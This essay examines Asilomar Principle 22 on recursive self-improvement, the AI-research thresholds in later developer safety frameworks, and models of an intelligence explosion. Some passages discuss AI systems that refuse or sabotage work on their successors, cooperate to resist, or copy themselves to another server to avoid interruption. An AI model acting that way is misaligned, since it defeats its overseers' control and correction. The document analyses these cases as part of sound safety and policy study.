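# The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement and AI developers' later thresholds for automated AI research

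## The 2017 Asilomar principle and the safety policies that followed

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, company leaders and scholars agreed on them at a conference in California in January 2017. Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems that improve or copy themselves at a rapidly growing rate. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

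Three companies that build the most capable AI models later wrote their own rules on the subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. These policies describe levels of ability at which a model requires more care, including a level for AI that can carry out or speed up AI research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for AI research, the first recorded crossing of such a threshold.

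### The conference and the vote

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the 2017 meeting. Technology entrepreneurs and academics had founded FLI in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. The meeting was a sequel to FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, as CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, noted in its report on the event. FLI held it at the conference grounds where some 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, had met in 1975 to agree on the conditions for lifting a voluntary halt to research on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. As Blue and Hogan (2024) recount in *Getting democracy wrong*, in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the biologists' containment rules into guidelines for the research it funded. The AI principles had no such backing and are a voluntary commitment by the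 people who sign them.

FLI described how it drafted the principles in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Before the meeting, its staff read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlap. They then surveyed the people who were to attend and revised the list heavily using their suggestions. At Asilomar, small breakout groups added several principles, improved others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the attendees how much they supported each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

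The nine-in-ten threshold applied to the wording of the principles, and people can support the same wording for different reasons. Principle 19, for example, warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and two signatories read it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which he thought was a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that. A text that needs the support of nine-tenths of such a group tends to be general, and FLI's account includes no separate figure or discussion for Principle 22 that would show how its supporters understood it.

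Blue and Hogan object that the conference was by invitation only. They argue that this kind of meeting lets the people who build a technology set the terms on which the public and regulators later discuss it. They also find many of the principles vague. Because FLI picked the guests, the 90% figure measures agreement only within that group. The number of guests is unclear. Blue and Hogan put it at over 1,000, which is hard to believe of an invitation-only meeting that worked in small groups, and which may be a count of signatories. After the conference, FLI opened the list for signature. GeekWire reported early in 2017 that more than 800 people had signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

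### The text of Principle 22

FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its 23 principles under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Principle 22, the fourth of the five longer-term issues, covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

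The other four principles in the group are broader. They call for caution about assuming upper limits on AI capabilities (19), care in proportion to advanced AI's potential to profoundly change the history of life on Earth (20), planning that matches the expected impact of AI's risks, especially catastrophic ones (21), and superintelligence that serves widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity (23). Principle 22 is the only one of the five that addresses a particular technical process. It is also one of only three on the whole list that use "must", while nearly all the others use "should". This special treatment reflects an older argument that a machine able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" too fast for people to manage. Principle 22 clearly requires safety measures but leaves nearly everything else open, including how fast "rapidly" is and who has to apply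 the measures.

### Frameworks and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it does when it finds them. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time.) METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to publish one, and four more agreed later.

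Most of the policies are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to severe harm. For instance, the system might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might automate AI research and so bring on every other danger sooner. The developer then sets the threshold by working out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm possible. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and defines them as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause the harm. Developers then test their models against the thresholds, usually before release and often during training as well.

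When a model approaches or reaches the threshold, the developer has to add protection. This includes securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and restricting what users can get the model to do. METR also found that nine of the twelve companies had named circumstances in which they would halt a model's deployment, and eight had named circumstances in which they would halt its development.

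OpenAI's framework has two levels with different duties. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The difference matters particularly for self-improvement because a company can use a model for AI research without ever selling it.

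In the first RSP, Anthropic tied its capability levels to sets of required protections called AI Safety Levels. It also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic changed that structure in the third version, which took effect in February 2026, by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

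### The versions so far

All three companies have revised their frameworks, Anthropic most often. The dates for Anthropic in the table below come from its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) and from the changelog in the latest known version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Framework | First version | Later versions | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0, 15 October 2024; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 3.0, 24 February 2026; 3.1, 2 April 2026; 3.2, 29 April 2026; 3.3, 26 May 2026 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
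| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | December 2023 | None between the first version and the latest | Version 2, April 2025 (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it) |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | 2.0; 3.0, in force by December 2025 | 3.1, 2026 (with signs of a further revision in September 2026) |

The version number matters because the thresholds have changed. In version 2.1 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. In version 3.1 it reworded the successor to that threshold. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean twice the productivity of researchers, when Anthropic meant twice the progress in AI capabilities.

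OpenAI's position in late 2026 is less clear. In August the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It was still using the existing framework two weeks later, on 1 September, when it designated Astra in *Path to Astra* as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

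OpenAI also uses a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control over AI among other risks, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that under these rules training takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop the output of a model in research use within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards may turn out to be part of the rewrite. No replacement for the April 2025 thresholds is known.

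Google may already have gone beyond version 3.1. *Google raises security level to 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that the company had raised its security level for three types of capability and added "tracked" tiers below some of its red lines. A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the company's new model against both CCLs and "TCLs", presumably the same tracked tiers. It is unclear whether Google gave these changes a new version number.

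### Descent or resemblance

The three frameworks resemble Principle 22 in subject and form. METR's survey lists the relevant risk as "Autonomous AI Research and Development" for Anthropic, "AI Self-improvement" for OpenAI and "Machine Learning R&D" for Google DeepMind. Like the principle, each framework requires a developer to take certain precautions if its system can do a certain thing.

The principles and the later policies also have some personal links. Hassabis signed the principles in 2017, and his company published the FSF seven years later. Blue and Hogan list a DeepMind researcher, Viktoriya Krakovna, among FLI's founders. In March 2023, FLI quoted the principles in an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, to give laboratories and experts time to develop safety protocols. Anthropic published the first RSP half a year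 later.

None of this shows that the companies' policies derived from the Asilomar principle. Hassabis signed all 23 principles at once, so his signature is little evidence of what his staff consulted in 2024. FLI's letter quoted Principle 20, on the importance of advanced AI, not the principle on recursive self-improvement, and no known document connects the letter with Anthropic's policy. Blue and Hogan credit the Asilomar list with helping to set the agenda for later sets of ethical principles, but those are a different kind of document from a company's rules for testing and securing its own models.

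The companies and METR give a different origin. METR says it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023 and that the first pilot followed that September. METR has an interest in the credit, though the date fits the first RSP. In the introduction to RSP 3.4, Anthropic attributes the policy's current form to its own experience and to the problem that one developer's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on. Its changelog includes missed deadlines, readers' questions and second thoughts about particular thresholds. Anthropic does not mention Asilomar in either place, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not mention it in the passages explaining what their thresholds are for.

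The wider group of policies also makes it less likely that Principle 22 was their common source. Only six of the twelve companies in METR's survey list AI research or self-improvement among the threats they cover. Meta, for example, names cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not self-improvement. Of the three threats METR found most often, two (biological weapons and cyberattacks) have no particular connection with the principle.

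FLI has not claimed credit for the frameworks either, even when it had good reason to. On 18 November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accusing the company of weakening its RSP and removing "key tripwires" for self-improvement. Principle 22 covers self-improvement, and FLI still describes itself on its website as best known for the Asilomar principles. Yet it held Anthropic to the company's own earlier promises and warnings and did not mention the principle.

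The lack of a citation is, on its own, only weak evidence that the principle did not influence the policies, because companies seldom footnote the ideas in their policies and ideas passed on in conversation leave no written record. But given METR's account and the absence of any written evidence of influence, the most likely explanation is that the conference participants and the later policy writers were both familiar with the argument about an intelligence explosion. As far as is known, none of the three companies ever committed to carrying out Principle 22, so a threshold that falls short of it does not break a promise to the signatories. Hassabis, who was a signatory, comes closest to being an exception.

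## What the principle's wording covers and leaves open

As far as is known, the Future of Life Institute never published an explanation of Principle 22. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to follow-up essays on privacy, income inequality, the arms race and other subjects from the list, but no title refers to recursive self-improvement or self-replication. In *Patrick Lin Interview*, *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* and *Bart Selman Interview*, Conn (2017) asked three signatories about particular principles. All three interviews included a question on Principle 21, but none included one on Principle 22. Any interpretation therefore has to rest on the principle's wording, and nearly every phrase can be read narrowly or broadly.

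### The phrases one by one

Read narrowly, "designed to" covers only systems built to improve or copy themselves. A broader reading also covers systems whose builders could foresee self-improvement but didn't aim for it. Some researchers do aim for it. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that people will inevitably build self-improving AI and that he can do the most good by helping to make it safe. His work falls under the principle on either reading, whatever his motives.

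The choice between the narrow and broad readings matters most for general-purpose models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to progress gradually from helping programmers to making scientific discoveries, and one remarked that a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at machine-learning research. A company could therefore set out to build a product for programmers and end up with a system that can do AI research. The narrow reading would not cover that system, but developers can apply that reading at the planning stage, whereas the broad reading requires them to forecast what a model will be able to do.

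The principle applies to systems "designed to" improve themselves in a way that "could lead to" rapid improvement. It therefore covers a developer who intends a system to improve itself, even if nobody intended the improvement to be fast.

Read narrowly, "recursively self-improve" means that a program rewrites itself. Gizmodo's report on the conference explained the phrase this way, as an AI continually improving its own source code. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) sets out the standard account behind this reading, in which an AI that can improve itself will do so because greater ability is useful for almost any goal, and the improved version can then improve itself further. On the broad reading, the improvement happens across a line of systems, each helping to build the next. Field and colleagues add that a system might improve its hardware.

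The narrow reading leaves very little to regulate in present-day models. Most of what such a model can do comes from its weights, and companies usually make progress by training a new model and leaving the old one unchanged. The broad reading covers that practice, but it leaves unclear how much of the work people can do before the improvement stops counting as "self"-improvement. The South African technology site Stuff defines recursive self-improvement as the point when AI systems can improve themselves "by themselves", but Principle 22 does not include that condition.

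Because the principle says "or self-replicate," a system can fall under it by copying itself without becoming more capable. On a narrow reading, a system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without a person's help. On a broad reading, it self-replicates whenever its own actions increase the number of copies running. The broad reading includes much harmless software, such as a web service that automatically starts more instances of itself when traffic rises. Neither reading covers a company that starts ten thousand copies of its own model, because the company does the copying, although the result may be the same as if the model had copied itself.

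One uncertainty in the phrase "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity" is how likely the outcome has to be. Lin, a philosopher, and Yampolskiy took opposite approaches to small probabilities of catastrophe when they discussed Principle 21, on planning for AI's risks, with Conn. Lin said that multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny probability can give a misleading answer. Yampolskiy said that even a small probability of extinction matters greatly once it is multiplied by everyone it would affect. Someone who reasons like Yampolskiy will read "could" as "conceivably could", which covers nearly every serious attempt at self-improvement. Someone who shares Lin's worry will want evidence that the outcome is plausible.

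The principle also leaves open what counts as rapid. Improvement can be recursive and still level off. Suppose the first round raises a system's test score by 20 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 40 points. If each round instead raises the score by 20%, the score doubles within four rounds, but those rounds might take a week each or two years each. On the narrow reading, "rapidly" covers only growth that outruns people's ability to supervise it, while on the broad one it covers anything faster than the field's usual pace. It is also unclear whether "quality" means skill at one task or general ability.

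The phrase "must be subject to" in Principle 22 does not specify who must apply the measures. By contrast, Principle 5 on the Future of Life Institute's list addresses teams developing AI systems, and Principle 9 gives designers and builders a responsibility for the moral implications of what they make. Principle 22 could be read as addressing only builders, or as also addressing governments, which would have to impose the measures on builders who do not want them. The phrase also does not specify when the measures must begin, so a developer could claim to comply by adding them just before releasing a system that had been improving itself for months in the laboratory.

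"Strict safety and control measures" has to mean more than ordinary care, since under Principle 6 all AI systems should already be safe and secure throughout their operation. Read narrowly, the phrase means containment, where people keep the system in a closed environment and can stop it. Read broadly, it includes anything that lowers the risk, such as testing, security against theft, or outside audits. The "and" suggests that good test results are not enough if nobody can halt the system.

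Yampolskiy told Conn that people will lose all control over superintelligent systems. If he is right, no measure is strict enough for a system on its way to superintelligence, and the principle amounts to a ban. Most people probably did not read it that way in 2017, because requiring measures for a system presupposes that somebody may build it. The Future of Life Institute explicitly called for a prohibition in its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

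### Six hard cases

In November 2016, two months before the conference, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a method for automating the design of neural networks, known as neural architecture search. A controller network proposed a design, software trained a network of that design and measured its accuracy, and the controller used the result to improve its proposals. Google researchers extended the method to larger image-recognition networks in 2017. The method used AI to improve AI, but the networks it found did not carry out the next search, so the process was not recursive and the principle does not apply.

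It came fairly close, though. Zoph and Le also used the method to search for a component of language-processing networks, and found one that outperformed the standard one they had built the controller from. Someone could have rebuilt the controller with the new component and run the search again, which would have met the "recursively" condition. Whether the principle applied would then have depended on whether the gains were rapid.

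Read literally, the principle covers DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program published in October 2017 that learned by playing against itself. It began with random play, trained on the results, and used the improved network to play the next games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It fits the principle's wording because its makers designed it to improve, each round built on the last, and the quality of its play rose very fast.

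Hardly anyone can have meant the principle to cover AlphaGo. AlphaGo's makers were at Asilomar, and Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) presents the program's continued improvement since the Lee Sedol match as remarkable, without suggesting that it called for strict control. A reader can sensibly conclude that the principle does not apply, because skill at Go does not help a program build better AI or escape supervision. But that conclusion depends on a condition about which abilities matter, which the principle's text does not contain.

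In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and kept re-infecting machines until many were too slow to use. It fits the principle's terms "designed to", "self-replicate" and "rapidly increasing quantity" better than anything an AI laboratory has set out to build, and falls outside the principle only because it was not an AI system. A worm that used a language model to break into new machines would be covered, even if the model never became more capable. But the principle can do little about people who intend harm, since they are unlikely to have signed it or to care about following it.

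A company might build an assistant to manage servers, only for the assistant to copy itself to a second server to avoid an interruption. On the narrow reading of "designed to", the principle does not apply, because nobody designed the assistant to copy itself. This is awkward, since an unplanned copy is more worrying than a planned one because it means the developers did not understand their system. The best reading is that the principle applies from the moment the developers find out. If they then keep running the assistant unchanged, they have accepted the copying as part of its design, although the first copy remains uncovered.

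The Beijing consensus of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, avoids this gap. As quoted by Field and colleagues, it states that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The rule applies to what a system does, regardless of its designers' intentions.

The narrow reading of "self-improve" excludes a model that helps train its successor but never alters itself, while the broad reading includes it if the successor in turn helps train the next model. The broad reading is better here because people worry about a series of ever more capable systems, whether each one edits the last or replaces it. But "helps" is a broad word that covers both removing duplicate pages from the training data and inventing a better training method. If the first counts, the principle covers routine work at any company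 that uses its own models to prepare data. The principle should apply to a model that does the second and not to one that only does the first, but its wording sets no threshold between them.

Field and colleagues divide the path their interviewees described into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles by itself. A laboratory whose staff direct the research while AI writes most of the code is at the second stage. On the narrow reading, the principle does not apply to this laboratory because no system is improving itself. On the broad reading it does, because the models and the staff together form a process that could lead to rapid improvement.

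Stuff reports that Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement. That may well be true if the term means AI improving itself unaided. Principle 22 could still apply, because "could lead to" covers where a process may go as well as how far it has got. One academic whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that in the final stage humans would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them from the process. A rule that took effect only then would come too late to shape how the process was built. Still, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence by itself that the principle applies, since AI can write a lot of code without research moving any faster. The principle should apply to Anthropic if its models are also improving noticeably faster than before.

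### Eight unanswered questions

The cases keep running into the same omissions. A developer who wanted to follow Principle 22 would need answers to eight questions.

1. **Which ability counts?** Candidates include writing code, running experiments, choosing what to research, and setting up copies on other machines. Go does not belong on the list, but the text gives no reason to leave it off.

2. **How does anyone measure it?** In four of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers suggested tracking the length of the tasks AI can complete, from software jobs of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. Productivity is another possibility, and the two need not move together.

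3. **Against what baseline?** One interviewee expected tools that would multiply his coding speed by five. That could mean five times the speed of a programmer with no AI at all or of the same programmer with last year's tools. In a company whose tools improve every year, the second standard becomes harder to meet each time.

4. **At what speed?** "Rapidly" has no number and no unit of time.

5. **Whom does the principle bind?** It might be the builder, the owner of the computers, or a person who downloads a published model and modifies it. A resolution introduced in the California legislature in 2023, whose text LegiScan holds, recited Principle 22 word for word, but it did so in a "whereas" clause, which gives background and imposes no duty on anyone.

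6. **Which measures does it require?** The Beijing consensus names one, human approval. Principle 22 gives only the adjective "strict", and two developers with very different precautions could both claim to satisfy it.

7. **Who judges whether a system qualifies?** Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, repeated to Conn a point he had heard at another conference: the person who writes a program is often the only one who knows exactly what is in it. Outsiders may see even less in future. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, whose author had attended FLI's 2015 conference but received no invitation to Asilomar, proposed a principle that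 would have helped here. The list as it stands asks for transparency after a system causes harm and in judicial decisions, and otherwise only encourages it as part of research culture.

8. **What happens if the measures are missing?** Gizmodo noted in 2017 that developers could violate the principles without consequences. The text does not even call on them to stop work until the measures are in place.

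### Whether a consensus principle had to be this general

The obvious defence of the principle's general wording is that nothing more specific would have reached the 90% threshold. Even mild wording caused arguments. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", yet heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows over them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had a similar reason for keeping a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI to one sentence. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he feared that a longer text would obscure the core message and lead people to object to small details.

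Some participants also saw general wording as useful in itself. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the principle on beneficial intelligence in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. His argument also applies to Principle 22, though he was not discussing it. Lin told Conn that the principles were "top level" and would take work to clarify. Yampolskiy described them to Conn as a guide to future research on problems that mostly had no settled solution.

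There is a good case for leaving numbers out of Principle 22, and its loose wording has probably lasted better than exact wording would have. In January 2017 nobody had a system whose contribution to AI research they could have measured, and GeekWire wrote that the principle could inspire a science-fiction plot. Any figure would have been a guess, and a precise definition might well have described the wrong thing. If the drafters had limited the principle to programs that edit their own source code, it would have little bearing on the models companies train today.

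The defence is much weaker for the last four questions, because deciding who has a duty, who checks, and what follows from a breach does not require a forecast of the technology. Garbowski (2017), in *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, objected within months that many of the terms had no clear definition, and argued that such a code needs effective means of supervision. Experts can also agree on specific text. The biologists' containment rules of 1975 were specific enough to become government guidelines. Their task was easier, as Blue and Hogan point out that they kept to laboratory risks they understood, whereas the 2017 meeting took in speculative dangers and also included economists, lawyers and philosophers. But the Beijing consensus addresses self-improving AI itself and still names a required measure in one sentence.

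The omissions may also have a less flattering explanation. Fortune suggested that the extinction statement's lack of detail attracted the heads of AI companies because it left their future options open. Principle 22 restricts its signatories just as little. The published record doesn't show whether anyone supported it for that reason, and Selman's explanation may be enough. He told Conn that most of the principles simply sounded reasonable over lunch.

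In comments to Gizmodo, Lin defended unenforced norms by citing the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, respected anyway. The example is weaker now, because the United States approved sending such mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Lin was less confident when he spoke to Conn, saying that people would be "in for a rough ride" if norms and principles were their main line of defence. General wording was a reasonable way to begin if somebody later added definitions and duties, but the principles included no procedure for adding them.

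## The argument for controlling self-improving AI

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

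He did not conclude that people should hold back. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached a condition to his optimism, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Getting from his argument to a rule like Principle 22 takes four premises:

1. AI can do the work that improves AI.
2. The feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate.
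3. Accelerating progress outruns testing, safeguards and institutions.
4. Measures that begin at a trigger, such as a capability threshold, reduce the danger.

Good argued for AI's ability to do the work and took the strength of the feedback for granted.

### Whether AI can do the research

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at AI research. The same claim about companies' current systems needs evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collected much of that evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper, dated 28 September 2026, has 22 authors, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

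The best AI systems reportedly complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, but in 2023 they managed only tasks that take a few seconds. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. By Anthropic's own count, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year.

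Research also includes steps that AI does badly or not at all. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that people still set the broad direction of research and make the decisions that are hard to reverse. These steps limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. Automating half of the remaining work would double that speed, so companies have more and more to gain from removing the last human steps.

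In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated a 60% or greater chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. This is one person's estimate, and he co-founded a company working towards such a system. AI can already do much of the work that improves AI, but it is not yet clear that it can do all of it.

### Whether AI would want to

An AI system that could improve itself might have a reason not to. People worry that a more capable system will pursue goals that conflict with theirs. In a May 2024 paper, the law professor Salib argues that an AI system faces the same problem, because a more capable version of itself may have goals that conflict with its own. He describes such systems as "fearing" improvement, but his argument depends only on their acting to protect their goals.

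A new version given the same written objective may still learn a different goal. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, and the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use, because it had learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. A system that trains its successor runs the same risk, and it cannot copy its learned goals across, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The system could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but the copies would compete with each other if each wanted to maximise its own output.

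Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with the original's goals. He expects recognising the risk to be the easiest and alignment the hardest. A system would then see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level if the choice were left to AI systems. He also argues that they could cooperate to resist an arms race more easily than people can.

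Salib's argument has little force against what AI companies are doing now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea was a feedback process in technology, which can include people as well as AI. When people are involved, the company decides to build the next model, and a reluctant system would have to refuse its share of the work or sabotage it. The company could retrain a system that refused, and the possibility of sabotage is a reason for stricter control. The argument does weaken the older picture of a system that improves itself on its own initiative. Salib still favours careful regulation of AI, but wants more of it aimed at other routes to catastrophe.

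### The returns to research

Even if AI did all the research, progress might not speed up. Better software provides more or better AI researchers, but the easy discoveries tend to come first, so each advance takes more research than the last. Researchers express this balance as the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

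Doubling capability therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI research effort grows in proportion to capability, the AI workforce does research twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one. This factor is about 0.89 for r = 1.2, which means progress accelerates, and about 1.35 for r = 0.7, which means it slows down.

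Small differences in r lead to large differences in time. The table is based on the assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use that figure as an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
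| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 15 months | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1.2 months | 1 week | 15 months |

Ten doublings multiply software capability by about a thousand. In this model, that could mean running a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but it does not mean that each one becomes a thousand times as clever.

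In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues put the averages of these estimates into a slightly more general model. In it, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Some of this speed comes from the average estimate that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6. That estimate fits poorly with the paper's own remark that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If twice the researchers made discoveries only twice as fast, and r stayed at about 1.4, the same calculation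 would put the tenfold speedup at about 23 months.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in a field, so their estimate of r depends on where they drew the field's boundaries. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The underlying models of innovation have also fit well only when growth was a few per cent a year. Taken literally, they predict infinite progress in a finite time whenever r stays above 1.

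In reality r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore also models how far away those limits are and how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. That initial speed-up could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a day's research takes an AI about 500,000 tokens. The company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that it stops serving customers and that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

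### What fixed computing power does

The model above holds the number of chips constant. The AI workforce can still grow, because software that halves the computing each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and millions of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that doubling either one alone raises research output by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. If computing for experiments stays fixed, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 that factor is 1.26, so progress slows down, whereas under the simpler formula it speeds up. Acceleration would require r above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

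Eth and Davidson (2025) considered this objection in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and found possible ways around it. The main one is that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient too, as they note in a summary of the report. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments after each doubling, the effective computing power for experiments grows along with labour, and the original formula applies again.

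That reply works only if the experiments can stay small. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest, and those models keep growing, greater efficiency does not help, because it makes the experiments and the largest models more efficient in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues report that, in a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu based on limited data, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody has shown whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale.

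Training also needs computing power, and some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are useful mainly in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms can raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. At that limit, capability stops rising until the developer gets more chips.

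The same dependence makes the published estimates of r hard to interpret. They come from years when computing grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with fixed computing. But researchers may have favoured algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs, and they might find other kinds of algorithm if computing stopped growing.

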